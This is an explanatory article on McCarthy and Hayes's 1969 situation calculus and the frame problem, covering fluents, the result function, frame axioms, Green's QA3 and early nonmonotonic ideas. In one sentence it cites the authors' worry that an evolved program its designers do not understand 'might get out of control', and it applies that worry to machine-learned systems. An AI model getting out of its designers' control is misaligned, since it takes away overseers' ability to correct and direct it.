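# Situation calculus and the frame problem

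## Why McCarthy wanted a logic of action

The situation calculus is a notation in mathematical logic for describing actions and what they change. The frame problem is that anyone who describes an action in this notation seems to have to state everything the action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a computer program that would decide what to do by proving, from a store of facts, that some course of action would reach its goal. They needed a language for those facts, and the frame problem appeared when they wrote some of them down. Logicians have worked on remedies ever since. Philosophers adopted the name for the wider question of how a mind or a program finds what is relevant to a decision without going through everything it knows. People face a related difficulty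 when they try to give an AI system a goal without listing everything it should leave alone.

John McCarthy trained as a mathematician, gave artificial intelligence its name in 1955 and invented the programming language Lisp. By 1969 he was at Stanford University. The situation calculus was only partly a Stanford product, because his co-author, Patrick Hayes, was at Edinburgh. The University of Edinburgh's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* describes Edinburgh as one of the few centres in the world then working on AI. A profile of the computer scientist Alan Bundy by Archives of IT lists Hayes in the university's Metamathematics Unit around 1971. Bernard Meltzer ran that unit and also helped edit *Machine Intelligence 4*, the volume in which McCarthy and Hayes published their paper. They thank the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Defense Department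 and the British Science Research Council for funding.

### The Advice Taker

The plan was McCarthy's, and it was more than ten years old. He presented it in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy 1958) at a symposium on the "mechanisation of thought processes", which the National Physical Laboratory held in England in November 1958. The proceedings came out the next year. The paper proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which McCarthy meant to build with Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. Existing programs that handled logical formulas proved theorems of logic and geometry, and their programmers had put the methods for finding a proof into the code. The Advice Taker would hold sentences about ordinary things like desks and cars, and as far as possible its search methods would be sentences too. Someone could improve its behavior by giving it new sentences, with little or no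 knowledge of how it worked inside.

McCarthy wanted programs that could learn from being told things. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but no existing or proposed scheme could discover an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy thought that a program would have to be able to take in such a principle from a teacher before it could find one for itself. Programmers give commands, which run faster than statements, but teachers mostly make statements. A statement can draw on what the hearer already knows and has consequences that nobody needs to spell out. It also depends little on the order in which statements are given, so the teacher can add an afterthought. Three decades later, *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (McCarthy 1990) still made much the same argument, that whoever supplies a fact need not know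 how the receiver works or what it will use the fact for. The paper compared the usual way of teaching a program, by altering its code or its database, to "education by brain surgery".

His example in 1958 was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program has sixteen premises. Some give locations: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county). One rule covers walking: if two spots lie within a walkable place and I am at the first, I can walk to the second. Another covers driving: if two places lie within a drivable area, the car is at the first and I am at the car, I can drive to the second. A further rule puts me at the place I have gone to, and one premise states the goal, want(at(I, airport)). Two more record that the home is walkable and the county drivable, and another lets the program chain locations together: if the desk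 is at home and home is in the county, then the desk is in the county. The last three premises are general ones about plans. From all these the program is to derive, among other things:

- If I am at the desk, walking from the desk to the car brings it about that I am at the car.
- If I am at the car, driving from home to the airport brings it about that I am at the airport.
- So the walk followed by the drive leads from the desk to the airport.
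- do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The last line has the form of an order, and the program carries out any order it derives. The core of the approach is that the program derives the action as the conclusion of an argument, without anyone having written a routine for getting to airports.

### The logic behind it

Three of McCarthy's premises are enough to introduce the logic that the later attempts at the frame problem use. In standard notation they are:

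1. At(desk, home)
2. At(home, county)
3. ∀x ∀y ∀z ((At(x, y) ∧ At(y, z)) → At(x, z))

"At" is a *predicate*, a symbol for a property or relation. The signs ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is") are *quantifiers*. The sign ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The third line therefore means that, for any x, y and z, if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Formulas used as starting points, like these three, are *axioms*.

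A *model* is a way of making the axioms true. We build one by choosing some objects, then specifying which object each name stands for and which pairs of objects the predicate holds of. For example, suppose the objects are the desk, the home, the county and a car, and At holds only of the pairs (desk, home), (home, county) and (desk, county). All three axioms are true, so this is a model, although the car isn't at any place in it. A second model also puts the car at home, which by axiom 3 requires the car to be at the county too. There are infinitely many other models.

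Axioms *entail* a sentence if it is true in all their models. The three axioms entail At(desk, county). At(car, home) is false in the first model and true in the second, so the axioms entail neither it nor its denial. A program cannot check endlessly many models, but it can search for a proof, a chain of steps that leads from the axioms to the conclusion by fixed rules. In classical logic, a sentence can be proved from a set of axioms exactly when they entail it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains. McCarthy could therefore hope to get sound decisions from a program that only manipulates symbols.

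Classical logic is also *monotonic*, meaning that new premises never remove old conclusions. McCarthy gives two reasons. First, a proof from a set of axioms is still a proof when the set grows, because the axioms it uses are still there. Second, every model of the larger set is also a model of the smaller one. If we add At(car, home) to the three axioms above, the first model is ruled out and the second stays. At(desk, county) is still true in every remaining model because it was true in all the original ones.

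In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Mathematicians want this, since a theorem should not lapse when someone proves another, but it causes trouble in reasoning about action. McCarthy's driving rule does not mention the battery, so his premises entail that the man, once at the car, can drive to the airport. The conclusion still follows if we add the premise that the battery is flat. Also adding a rule that nobody can drive a car with a flat battery makes the premises contradictory, and classical logic then permits any conclusion. People instead withdraw conclusions when they learn more. In the stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses, they infer that Tweety flies on hearing that Tweety is a bird, and take it back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Logics that allow this, called *nonmonotonic*, arrived only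 in the late 1970s, and the frame problem was one of the main reasons for inventing them.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience in 1958 and thought the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Several of his complaints in *Discussion of the Paper* were about the example. He argued that if "at" means "near", axiom 3 must be false, since otherwise everything would be near everything. He also questioned how "walk to your car" could follow from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the argument left out the time. McCarthy answered that "at" stood for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, and that he had offered the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He said the logic was to be faultless, even though nobody could guarantee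 the premises.

Bar-Hillel's main objection was harder to meet. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the sixteen it needed. McCarthy had sketched an answer in the paper. The program would collect premises by looking first at facts filed under the goal of being at the airport, then under the goal of being at any place, then under wanting anything at all. Bar-Hillel did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. He added that making the airport argument deductively sound would increase its complexity by many orders of magnitude.

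McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he held that the conceptual difficulties were already present in examples as small as his, and that adding complexity would be easy once someone had solved them. He was right that small examples contain the difficulties, since the frame problem shows up in examples with two or three facts. His claim that adding complexity would be easy has proved less accurate. In 1990 he himself described the Advice Taker as "still far from being immediately realizable", especially the part about expressing the search methods as sentences.

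### Facts and search

Bar-Hillel had also complained of unclear philosophical assumptions, and the 1969 paper is partly a reply to that complaint. McCarthy and Hayes granted that there were such assumptions and listed them: the physical world exists and contains some intelligent machines called people; the senses supply information that a machine can express internally; and common sense and science are both roughly correct. They thought that anyone writing an intelligent program has to assume this much, and that doing so allows them to set most of philosophy aside. Still, 35 of the paper's 58 references are to philosophical logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003).

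Their definition of intelligence has two parts. The *epistemological* part is a representation of the world from whose facts the solutions to problems follow. The *heuristic* part is the mechanism that uses this information to find a solution and decide what to do. In chess, the epistemological part is small because the rules fit on a page, and nearly all the difficulty is in the search. By contrast, a plan for getting to the airport has only two steps, but it is hard to state what one knows about cars, places and journeys so that the plan follows from it. McCarthy and Hayes judged that most earlier AI research had focused on search, and they devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological part.

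To separate the problem of representing facts from the problem of searching for a solution, McCarthy and Hayes described two imaginary programs. The "reasoning program", a descendant of the Advice Taker, looks for a strategy that it can prove will solve its problem, then carries it out. It needs adequate facts and enough ingenuity to find the proof. In the "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", a person supplies the proof line by line, and the program only checks each step and acts once the proof is complete. The Missouri program is enough for the paper's purposes, because if even a patient human cannot write the proof, the fault must lie in the facts or the language, and faster search will not fix it. The frame problem, in the sense that concerned McCarthy and Hayes, is a fault of this kind.

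McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that their assumptions might be wrong. People might be mistaken in concluding from introspection that they reason with facts at all, and some things might behave intelligently without being organized in that way. They also mentioned a different route to AI, simulating natural selection by mutating programs in a demanding environment. It had had no substantial success, but they thought it might work and that it was dangerous, because a program "intelligent in a way its designer did not understand might get out of control". They thought their own approach, through understanding what intelligence is, was likely to succeed sooner. That forecast was wrong, since the most capable AI systems of the 2020s came out of machine learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, the products of machine learning typically bear no discernible relation to logic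 and offer no obvious way to understand them at a conceptual level. Training differs from the simulated evolution of 1969, but the worry about designers who do not understand what they have made also applies to it.

### What a representation has to be good for

Before choosing a language for facts, McCarthy and Hayes asked what would make one adequate, using a gas as their example. Physicists treat a gas as a vast number of moving particles whose positions, velocities and excitations fix the state of the gas at any instant. They need this picture to derive the general properties of gases, but nobody ever determines the position or velocity of even one molecule. People know only the pressure, temperature and flow of a particular sample, often just as averages.

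The particle picture is *metaphysically adequate*, meaning that the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. For most purposes it is not *epistemologically adequate*, which requires that a person or machine can use the representation in practice to express the facts it actually has. A list of particles doesn't help anyone record that John is at home, that dogs chase cats, or what John's telephone number is. McCarthy later said of the gas that we could not obtain the data, the largest computers could not store it, and the fastest could not use it to predict anything. Adequacy also depends on the kind of fact, since ordinary language works well for what people tell each other but badly for what they know about how to recognize a face.

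Around 1949, as a graduate student, McCarthy pictured the brain and its environment as two interacting automata, machines that pass from one internal state to the next by fixed rules. He gave up the idea because it could not represent what the brain knows. The 1969 paper uses automata again to analyse what it means to say that someone *can* do something, and then lists their defects. The worst is that we never know a person well enough to list his internal states.

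McCarthy and Hayes tentatively proposed a further notion, *heuristic adequacy*. A representation is heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning actually used to solve a problem. The Advice Taker, whose search methods were to be written as sentences, would have needed such a language. The 1969 paper hardly pursues the idea. Its more modest aim is to find an epistemologically adequate language for common-sense facts about causes, abilities and knowledge.

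McCarthy's 1958 formulas, such as at(car, home), did not specify when they were true. His argument uses at(car, home) twice, first to show that the man can walk to the car and then to show that he can drive it away. The second use assumes that the walk did not move the car. After the man drove to the airport, at(car, home) would still be in memory, even though the car was no longer at home.

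## Situations, fluents and actions in the 1969 paper

These formulas needed another argument to show when they hold. McCarthy (1963) added it in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, a Stanford memo about the language that the Advice Taker would need. In the new notation, at(car, home, s) means that the car is at home in situation s. If s0 is the situation before the man sets out and s2 is the situation after he has parked at the airport, a program can store both at(car, home, s0) and ¬at(car, home, s2) without contradiction. The 1969 paper keeps the situation argument and adds a way to name the situation that an action would produce.

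### Situations and fluents

McCarthy and Hayes define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. (The logician Raymond Reiter later used the same word for a history of actions.) Nobody could describe a whole situation, so they do not try to. A program has only some facts about a situation, and it uses them to derive more facts about that situation, about later ones, and about ones that somebody could bring about.

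Some situations never occur. Suppose someone has offered Mr. Smith $250 for his car, and he is not going to accept. The situation in which he has sold it is only partly determined, so it is unclear, for instance, what mood he would be in or how quickly he would get back to his office. But enough is clear for him to decide against selling. McCarthy and Hayes also assume that any situation, together with the laws of motion, determines all later ones. They admit in a footnote that this is hard to reconcile with quantum mechanics, and that relativity makes "an instant" of the whole universe arbitrary. They go ahead because they think modern physics has no bearing on common-sense decisions.

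A *fluent* is a function that takes a situation as its argument. McCarthy borrowed the word from Newton, who used it for a quantity that depends on time. The fluent raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. Other fluents have numbers as values, like height(b, s), the height of a body b. Even the time is a fluent, time(s), because two alternative courses of action can lead to different situations at the same hour, so that the hour alone does not identify a situation. The 1958 rule for chaining locations together now becomes, for any situation s and any x, y and z:

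in(x, y, s) ∧ in(y, z, s) → in(x, z, s)

The same s appears in all three places. Otherwise, a program could combine the desk's location today with last year's location of the house trailer it stands in.

### What will happen and what would happen

To express causal laws, the paper uses an operator F. F(π, s) means that a situation in which the fluent π is true will come at some unspecified time after s. For example, a person who is out in the rain will get wet:

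∀x ∀p ∀s ((raining(x, s) ∧ at(p, x, s) ∧ outside(p, s)) → F(wet(p), s))

F can also express laws of physics. A textbook gives the equation for a falling body and explains its variables in prose, which a reasoning program cannot use, so McCarthy and Hayes put everything into the formula. If body b is falling in s, and height(b, s) + velocity(b, s) × t − ½gt² is greater than zero, then there will be a situation in which the time is time(s) + t, b is still falling, and its height equals that expression. The "greater than zero" condition limits the law to the time before b hits the ground.

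F describes the course that events will take. A program that is choosing between actions must compare what *would* follow from each of them, and for this the paper introduces the function result(p, σ, s). Here p is a person, σ is an action or a longer strategy, and s is a situation. The value of the function is the situation that results when p carries out σ, starting in s. If σ never comes to an end, the function has no value. The paper's first example concerns a safe:

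at(p, sf, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, sf) → open(sf, result(p, opens(sf, k), s))

The axiom means that if person *p* is at the safe *sf* in situation *s* and has a key *k* that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when *p* opens it with *k*. The fluents *has*, *at* and *open* take a situation as an argument because they can change. The predicate *fits* does not, because the axiom treats the fit between a key and a safe as permanent. Logicians now use the term *effect axiom* for a formula like this, which specifies what an action changes and under what conditions.

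Suppose that in situation S0 Mary is standing in front of safe A and has a key K that fits it. Substituting these names into the axiom gives open(A, result(Mary, opens(A, K), S0)), and a program can derive this even if Mary never touches the safe. The value of result is a situation, so another action can start from it. If Mary does α and then β, the outcome is result(Mary, β, result(Mary, α, S0)), which reads from the inside out.

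### Strategies as programs

Nested terms soon become unreadable, and they cannot express "keep walking until you see the sign". McCarthy and Hayes therefore write strategies in the style of ALGOL, a programming language of the time. Their main example is a man who walks 17 blocks south, turns right and walks on until he comes to Chestnut Street. In plain English the program is:

1. Face south and set a counter n to 0.
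2. If n is 17, go to step 4.
3. Walk a block, add 1 to n and go back to step 2.
4. Turn right.
5. Walk a block. If the street sign does not read "Chestnut Street", repeat this step.

They then replace every action with an assignment. "Walk a block" becomes s := result(p, walk-a-block, s), which sets s to the situation that results from walking a block in the old s. The strategy is now an ordinary program with two variables, n and s, and the mathematics for proving programs correct applies to it. A computer that carries out the strategy still has to treat the two variables differently, because it keeps n in its memory, while s stands for the state of the world, which the computer can change only by acting. The computer also has to perform an action, an observation, to read the street sign.

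In 1968 the computer scientist Zohar Manna had published a method for turning a program into a sentence of logic whose proof shows that the program stops and that a chosen condition holds when it does. In this case the condition is that John, who starts at his office, ends up at home. The method uses two auxiliary predicates: q1(n, s) marks that John has reached step 2 with count n in situation s, and q2(s) that he is looking at a sign in step 5. The premises are then:

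- q1(0, s) holds in the situation after John faces south.
- If q1(n, s) holds and n is not 17, q1 holds of n + 1 and the situation after he walks a block.
- If q1(n, s) holds and n is 17, q2 holds in the situation after he turns right and walks a block.
- If q2(s) holds and the sign does not read "Chestnut Street", q2 holds in the situation after he walks another block.
- If q2(s) holds and the sign does read "Chestnut Street", John is not at home in s.

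The last premise is the assumption that the strategy fails. If John gets home, the other premises imply that q2 holds in his final situation, and the last premise contradicts the fact that he is at home. If he walks forever or stops somewhere else, all five can be true together, since we can let q1 and q2 hold only at the points he reaches. We therefore prove that the strategy works by proving that the five premises are inconsistent with the facts.

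McCarthy and Hayes listed the facts that such a proof would need but did not write the proof out. These facts include the street plan, the effects of each action, what the sign will read, a principle of induction to show that the 17-block loop ends, and the fact that Chestnut Street is only finitely many blocks to the right. They suspected that the last of these might need second-order logic, which goes beyond the logic they had chosen by letting "for all" range over properties as well as objects.

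### Knowing the combination

A safe with a combination lock raises a different difficulty. One might try to copy the key axiom and require that p "has" the combination. But if the combination is 34125, it is unclear what having the number 34125 would mean. The requirement is also unnecessary, because anyone who turns the dial to the right numbers opens the safe, even by luck. McCarthy and Hayes therefore write combination(sf) for the safe's combination, csafe(sf) for "sf is a combination safe", and opens2 for the act of working the dial:

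csafe(sf) ∧ at(p, sf, s) → open(sf, result(p, opens2(sf, combination(sf)), s))

This is true, but a burglar cannot use it. It allows him to prove that a certain action opens the safe, and he still does not know which action that is. McCarthy and Hayes call such a strategy infeasible for him. They add a further function, idea-of-combination(p, sf, s), for what p takes the combination to be in situation s. Dialing one's own idea of the combination is always feasible, if one has an idea at all. It will open the safe if the idea is right, that is, if:

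idea-of-combination(p, sf, s) = combination(sf)

This equation is how they write that p knows the combination. A program can prove from the equation and the axiom that dialing p's idea of the combination opens the safe. The function takes a situation as an argument, so an action can change its value. Looking something up is then an action after which one's idea of it is correct, and a strategy can include finding out a fact and using it, such as looking up a telephone number and dialing it.

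This approach needs a separate function for each kind of thing a person might know. A general operator, idea-of(p, combination(sf), s), would be more natural, but it conflicts with the rule that equals may replace equals. Suppose the safe's combination is 34125. Anyone who understands the number satisfies idea-of(p, 34125, s) = 34125. Replacing 34125 with combination(sf) gives idea-of(p, combination(sf), s) = combination(sf), which would mean that everyone who understands the number knows how to open the safe. McCarthy and Hayes kept the rule and gave up the operator. They expected that a program would eventually need a language that restricts the rule, since people handle such cases without trouble. For example, people who know that George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, and that Scott was the author, don't conclude that the king wondered whether Scott was Scott.

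Later in the paper, McCarthy and Hayes sketch a more general treatment based on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge. The relation shrug(p, s1, s2) holds if p, when actually in s2, might for all he knows be in s1. A person then knows a fact in s2 if it is true in every situation he might, for all he knows, be in. This treatment needs no special function for each topic. But they could not think of any plausible axioms connecting shrug with the passage of time, so, unlike the clumsier method that uses such functions, the sketch does not explain how someone comes to know something.

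### What changed after the 1963 memo

The memo already had situations and fluents. It also had F, under the name "cause", and McCarthy found only after writing most of the memo that the logician Arthur Prior had studied a similar operator. But the memo had no function like result. Instead, it treated actions as fluents. For example, moves(p, o, l) is true in situation s if p moves object o to location l in s. Another operator, can(p, π), means that p can make π true, and canult(p, π) means that p can ultimately bring about a situation in which π is true.

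McCarthy's main example is a monkey in a room with a box and a bunch of bananas hanging out of reach. From seven premises he proves canult(monkey, has(monkey, bananas)). The monkey can move the box under the bananas, which leads to a situation where it can climb the box, and climbing leads to one where it can reach the bananas. The conclusion is only that the monkey can get them, so a reader has to study the proof to find out how. In the 1969 paper, the strategy is part of the formula, and a program can reason about strategies as it does about boxes. McCarthy and Hayes note that this agrees with the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that a logic of action must count actions among the things that exist.

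The new function, *result*, also makes it easier to combine facts. Without it, "this will lead to the box being under the bananas" and "this will lead to the monkey being on the box" may describe different future situations, but the monkey needs both to be true at once. McCarthy's premise about climbing therefore has to mention the box's position twice. It says that if the box is at a place and the monkey climbs it, this will lead to a situation in which the monkey is on the box and the box is still at that place. With *result*, separate axioms can describe the same situation, though an axiom is still needed to state that the box stays where it is.

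### Green's theorem prover

McCarthy and Hayes claimed two main advances over the memo and over the work of Cordell Green, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute. Their formalism allowed proofs about strategies with loops and about strategies that acquire knowledge. Green, however, had a running program, QA3, which he described in the same volume as their paper, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*. QA3 stores facts as axioms and treats a question as a theorem to prove. It uses resolution, a method J. A. Robinson published in 1965, in which the program adds the assumption that the answer is no and searches for a contradiction.

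Green saw that the same method would produce plans. Suppose a robot is at point a in state s0, can move from a to b, and can move from b to c. Its effect axioms are:

- AT(a, s) → AT(b, move(a, b, s))
- AT(b, s) → AT(c, move(b, c, s))

The question is whether there is a state in which the robot is at c. QA3 adds the assumption that there is none. By the second axiom the robot can then never be at b, and by the first it can never be at a, which contradicts the fact that it is at a in s0. QA3 keeps track of the state in question throughout the proof and at the end prints move(b, c, move(a, b, s0)). Read from the inside out, this is the plan to go from a to b and then from b to c.

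QA3 answered all 23 questions in a set published by an earlier researcher, including 16 that a rival program had failed on, and it solved the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Each answer took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Green warned that these were test problems and did not show how the program would do on practical ones. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), prepared for a conference that May, he reported that QA3 solved the monkey and bananas problem after generating 28 formulas. It also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with three discs. He added that four discs could be much harder, and that many ways of stating the puzzle had led to no solution.

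The second paper also narrows the gap that McCarthy and Hayes claimed. Green considers an action that takes the robot to either b or c, without anyone knowing which. From the basic axioms, QA3 proves that the goal is reachable but returns two plans joined by "or", which leaves the robot in the same position as the burglar. With axioms for a test, it returns a usable plan in which the robot sees where it is and then takes the route from there. In another example, the plan includes getting information, because the robot asks a guide at b for the way to c. To make this work, Green assumes that the name of the path is identical with the state that results from asking, which is a less principled device than idea-of-combination. He had no loops, but he had programs that call themselves, and he thought many of these would be simple to convert into loops. McCarthy and Hayes still add a general method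 for proving that a strategy with loops succeeds, and an explicit way of writing what a person knows.

### Doubts about the formalism

McCarthy and Hayes thought their system better than its predecessors but "far from epistemological adequacy". One of their worries concerns the result function. They imagine asking someone how he would feel if he challenged a certain man to a duel and the man accepted. He might well reply that he can't imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. His feelings would depend on whether the words had popped out as though someone else controlled his voice or he had taken a drug that made him belligerent for a long time.

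The trouble comes from McCarthy and Hayes's assumption that each situation determines all later ones. If the man is not going to issue the challenge, no challenge follows from his situation. We must imagine the situation changed to get one, and different changes have different consequences. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that the result function is only an approximation for actions that will not occur, and that it is defined in certain representations of the world, not in the world itself. They call this a blemish and hope someone will find a better device.

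McCarthy and Hayes offered a partial defense, arguing that some representations are better than others. A Martian watching a meeting might treat all the heads in the room as one object and all the bodies as another. A second Martian could point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and continues to do so after the meeting ends. If there is one natural way to divide the world into people and things, we can ask what would happen if a person's output were different and everything else stayed the same. This works well for opening a safe, where the reason for the action hardly affects the outcome, but badly for the duel, where the question was about the man's own feelings.

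They were also unwilling to attach a probability to every sentence, as others had often suggested. They agreed that the language would eventually need statements about how likely events are, but they did not see how to assign a sentence containing "for all" or "there is" a probability that matched how strongly people believe it. They also objected that people ordinarily lack the information to assign such numbers, so a language that required them could not be used to express what people actually know. This second objection is stronger for the Advice Taker than for a program that can estimate probabilities from data, since people who tell the Advice Taker that the car is at home will rarely add a probability.

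## The frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes stated it

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while working on a strategy with only two steps. A person p looks up q's number in the phone book and then dials it. They wanted to prove that p will end up in conversation with q, and they wrote down seven premises:

1. In s0, p has a phone book.
2. In s0, q's number is in the book.
3. If p has the book and q's number is in it, then after looking it up, p's idea of the number is correct.
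4. If q is at home and p has a telephone, then p is in conversation with q after dialing q's number.
5. In s0, q is at home.
6. The object named Telephone is a telephone.
7. In s0, p has Telephone.

Let s1 be the situation after the lookup, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s0). The first three premises entail that idea-of-phone-number(p, q, s1) = phone-number(q), so p will dial the right number. But p dials in s1, so premise 4 requires at(q, home(q), s1) and has(p, Telephone, s1). The proof cannot continue because premises 5 and 7 give these facts only for s0.

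Human readers hardly notice the gap, because they take it for granted that opening a phone book doesn't make a telephone disappear. But the premises have models in which p loses his telephone whenever he looks something up, and others in which q leaves the house at that moment. The conclusion can be false in such models, so the premises do not entail it, and even the human who supplies proofs to the Missouri program could not prove it.

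McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by replacing premise 3 with a longer axiom. If r is the situation that results when p looks up q's number in s, the axiom is:

listed(q, Phone-book) ∧ has(p, Phone-book, s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ at(q, y, s) → idea-of-phone-number(p, q, r) = phone-number(q) ∧ has(p, x, r) ∧ at(q, y, r)

Substituting home(q) for y and Telephone for x supplies the two missing facts. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc". Where q is and what p owns have nothing to do with looking up a number, and the axiom includes them only because the next step of this plan depends on them. If p had to read the number by lamplight while dialing, the axiom would also need a clause for the lamp staying on. The repair also weakens the original premise, because at(q, y, s) is now a condition, and a program with no information about where q is can no longer derive that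 p learns the number.

### Counting the frame axioms

It is tidier to leave premise 3 unchanged and write the non-effects as separate formulas, one expressing that looking up a number leaves q where he was and another that p keeps what he had. Logicians call a formula expressing that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged a *frame axiom*. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write mn frame axioms.

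Suppose a program represents 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, and each action changes five fluents. Of the 100,000 pairs of an action and a fluent, 500 involve a change. The other 99,500 each need a frame axiom, which is 199 frame axioms for every change. Adding another action that changes five fluents requires 995 more frame axioms.

These are kinds of action and property, since one axiom with variables can cover every telephone and every person. But a store of common-sense knowledge would need a great many kinds of both. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, thought it unreasonable and even infeasible to write all the axioms down. He added that people manage without them, because we are not conscious of knowing many frame facts and do not recite them when we tell others what an action does. The first observation is weak evidence, since people may know things they are not conscious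 of. The second matters more for McCarthy's own project, the Advice Taker, which was supposed to learn from what people told it. People do not tell each other that moving a chair does not change its color.

### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses an example with just two actions, painting an object and moving it. If we leave out the person who acts, the effect axioms are:

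- color(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s))
- position(x, p, result(move(x, p), s))

In S0, object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue, which leads to S1, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to S2. The first axiom gives color(A, blue, S1), and the second gives position(A, garden, S2). The inference that fails is the one from color(A, blue, S1) to color(A, blue, S2). Neither axiom excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its color, so the program knows where A is at the end but not what color it is. For the same reason, it does not know where A is in S1, just after the painting. Two frame axioms fill these gaps:

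- color(x, c, s) → color(x, c, result(move(x, p), s))
- position(x, p, s) → position(x, p, result(paint(x, c), s))

The first of them carries the blue color over from S1 to S2. Both concern only the object that someone paints or moves. If there is also a table B in the house, the program cannot deduce whether B changes when someone moves or paints A. McCarthy's version of the example, with blocks, therefore has four non-effects. Moving a block changes no block's color and no other block's position, and painting a block changes no block's position and no other block's color. With two actions and two properties, this gives four frame axioms, which is the full mn. The 500 pairs that seemed to need no frame axiom in the larger example may need one for the objects that the action does not touch.

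A frame axiom can also turn out to be false. For example, an axiom might state that moving an object does not change its color, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving it into a pot of paint does. Because classical logic is monotonic, adding this exception would not cancel the old axiom. We would have to rewrite the axiom, and do so again each time we discovered another exception.

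We would instead like to write a single general assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless there is reason to think otherwise. This is the *inertia default*, which many researchers call the common sense law of inertia. The frame problem then becomes how to state this assumption in a formal language so that it has the right consequences. McCarthy and Hayes briefly sketched three ways to do this.

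### A frame of variables

Programming languages already have something like the inertia default. A program that executes x := 3 changes x and leaves y alone, and nobody has to write that y keeps its value. McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching a number of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes, on the understanding that all the others stay the same. Going from x to y would then be an assignment:

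location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

The value of tryfor(y, x) is y if p can get there, and x if something blocks the way. Without tryfor, the program would contain the instruction location(p) := y, which p might be unable to carry out.

McCarthy later wrote out the general axiom behind this proposal in notes titled *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980). If an action assigns the value a to the variable u, then the value of any variable v afterwards is a if v is the same variable as u, and otherwise whatever it was before. In the painting example, color(A) and position(A) are different variables, so assigning "garden" to position(A) leaves color(A) at "blue". This one axiom replaces all the frame axioms, leaving only one description to write for each action.

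The method depends on the fluents being independent of each other. Suppose we describe a stack of blocks with on(x, y), meaning that x rests directly on y, and then add above(x, y), meaning that x is anywhere higher in the same stack. Moving a block changes both, so a rule that changes on(x, y) and leaves everything else alone will leave false statements about what is above what. We can avoid this by treating "on" as primary and working out "above" from it. McCarthy doubted that common-sense knowledge in general divides into primary and secondary facts. If Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, for example, whether Pat's car and clothes went too depends on whether Pat was moving house or taking a trip. McCarthy and Hayes had already seen in 1969 that fluents which change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. They thought that ALGOL's way of nesting blocks of code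 might help but did not pursue it. SRI's planning program STRIPS adopted the method's basic idea the following year.

This first proposal gave the problem its name. McCarthy was thinking of the coordinate frames of geometry and physics, and he pictured the independent aspects of the world as attached to the frame, as positions are to a set of axes. In the 1970s, Marvin Minsky used "frame" for a data structure that describes a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. The frame problem "has nothing to do with frames" in Minsky's sense, according to *The Frame Problem*, a University of Texas course page, though the two are easy to confuse. In 1987 McCarthy thought that "persistence problem", which some people had begun to use, might have been a better name.

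### What is normally so

For their second proposal, McCarthy and Hayes added three operators to the language: normally(Φ), consistent(Φ) and probably(Φ). The program starts with a list of sentences and may extend it by these rules:

- It may add anything that follows from the sentences on the list.
- If Φ does not contradict the list, it may add consistent(Φ).
- From normally(Φ) and consistent(Φ), it may infer probably(Φ).
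- From Φ itself, it may also infer probably(Φ).
- If some sentences together imply Φ, and each of them is probably true, it may infer probably(Φ).

The premise about dialing is now weaker: if q is at home and p dials the number, they will *normally* be in conversation. If nothing on the list contradicts this, the program can infer that they probably will be. If the list also says that the telephone system has broken down, and that nobody gets into conversation while it is down, the second rule no longer applies and the inference fails. Adding premises can thus remove conclusions, which makes this an early sketch of a nonmonotonic logic. McCarthy and Hayes thought that it might handle many frame axioms in a similar way. For instance, one could write that an action normally leaves an object's color unchanged.

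McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless. No program can always decide whether a sentence is consistent with a list of others, so they suggested settling for the cases in which a particular proof procedure can show it. Rules of thumb can also conflict. If q normally answers when at home but normally does not answer during dinner, the program can infer from a call at dinnertime both that q will probably answer and that q probably won't. By the last rule it can then infer that a contradiction is probably true. McCarthy and Hayes expected this to happen and thought it should prompt the program to search for the source of the contradiction, but they did not say how the program should choose between the two rules of thumb.

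Because of the last rule, "probably" also cannot mean "with high probability". If each of 1,000 fluents independently has a 99% chance of keeping its value, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. But under the rules, a program that has inferred that each fluent probably keeps its value may infer that probably all of them do.

### Carrying everything forward

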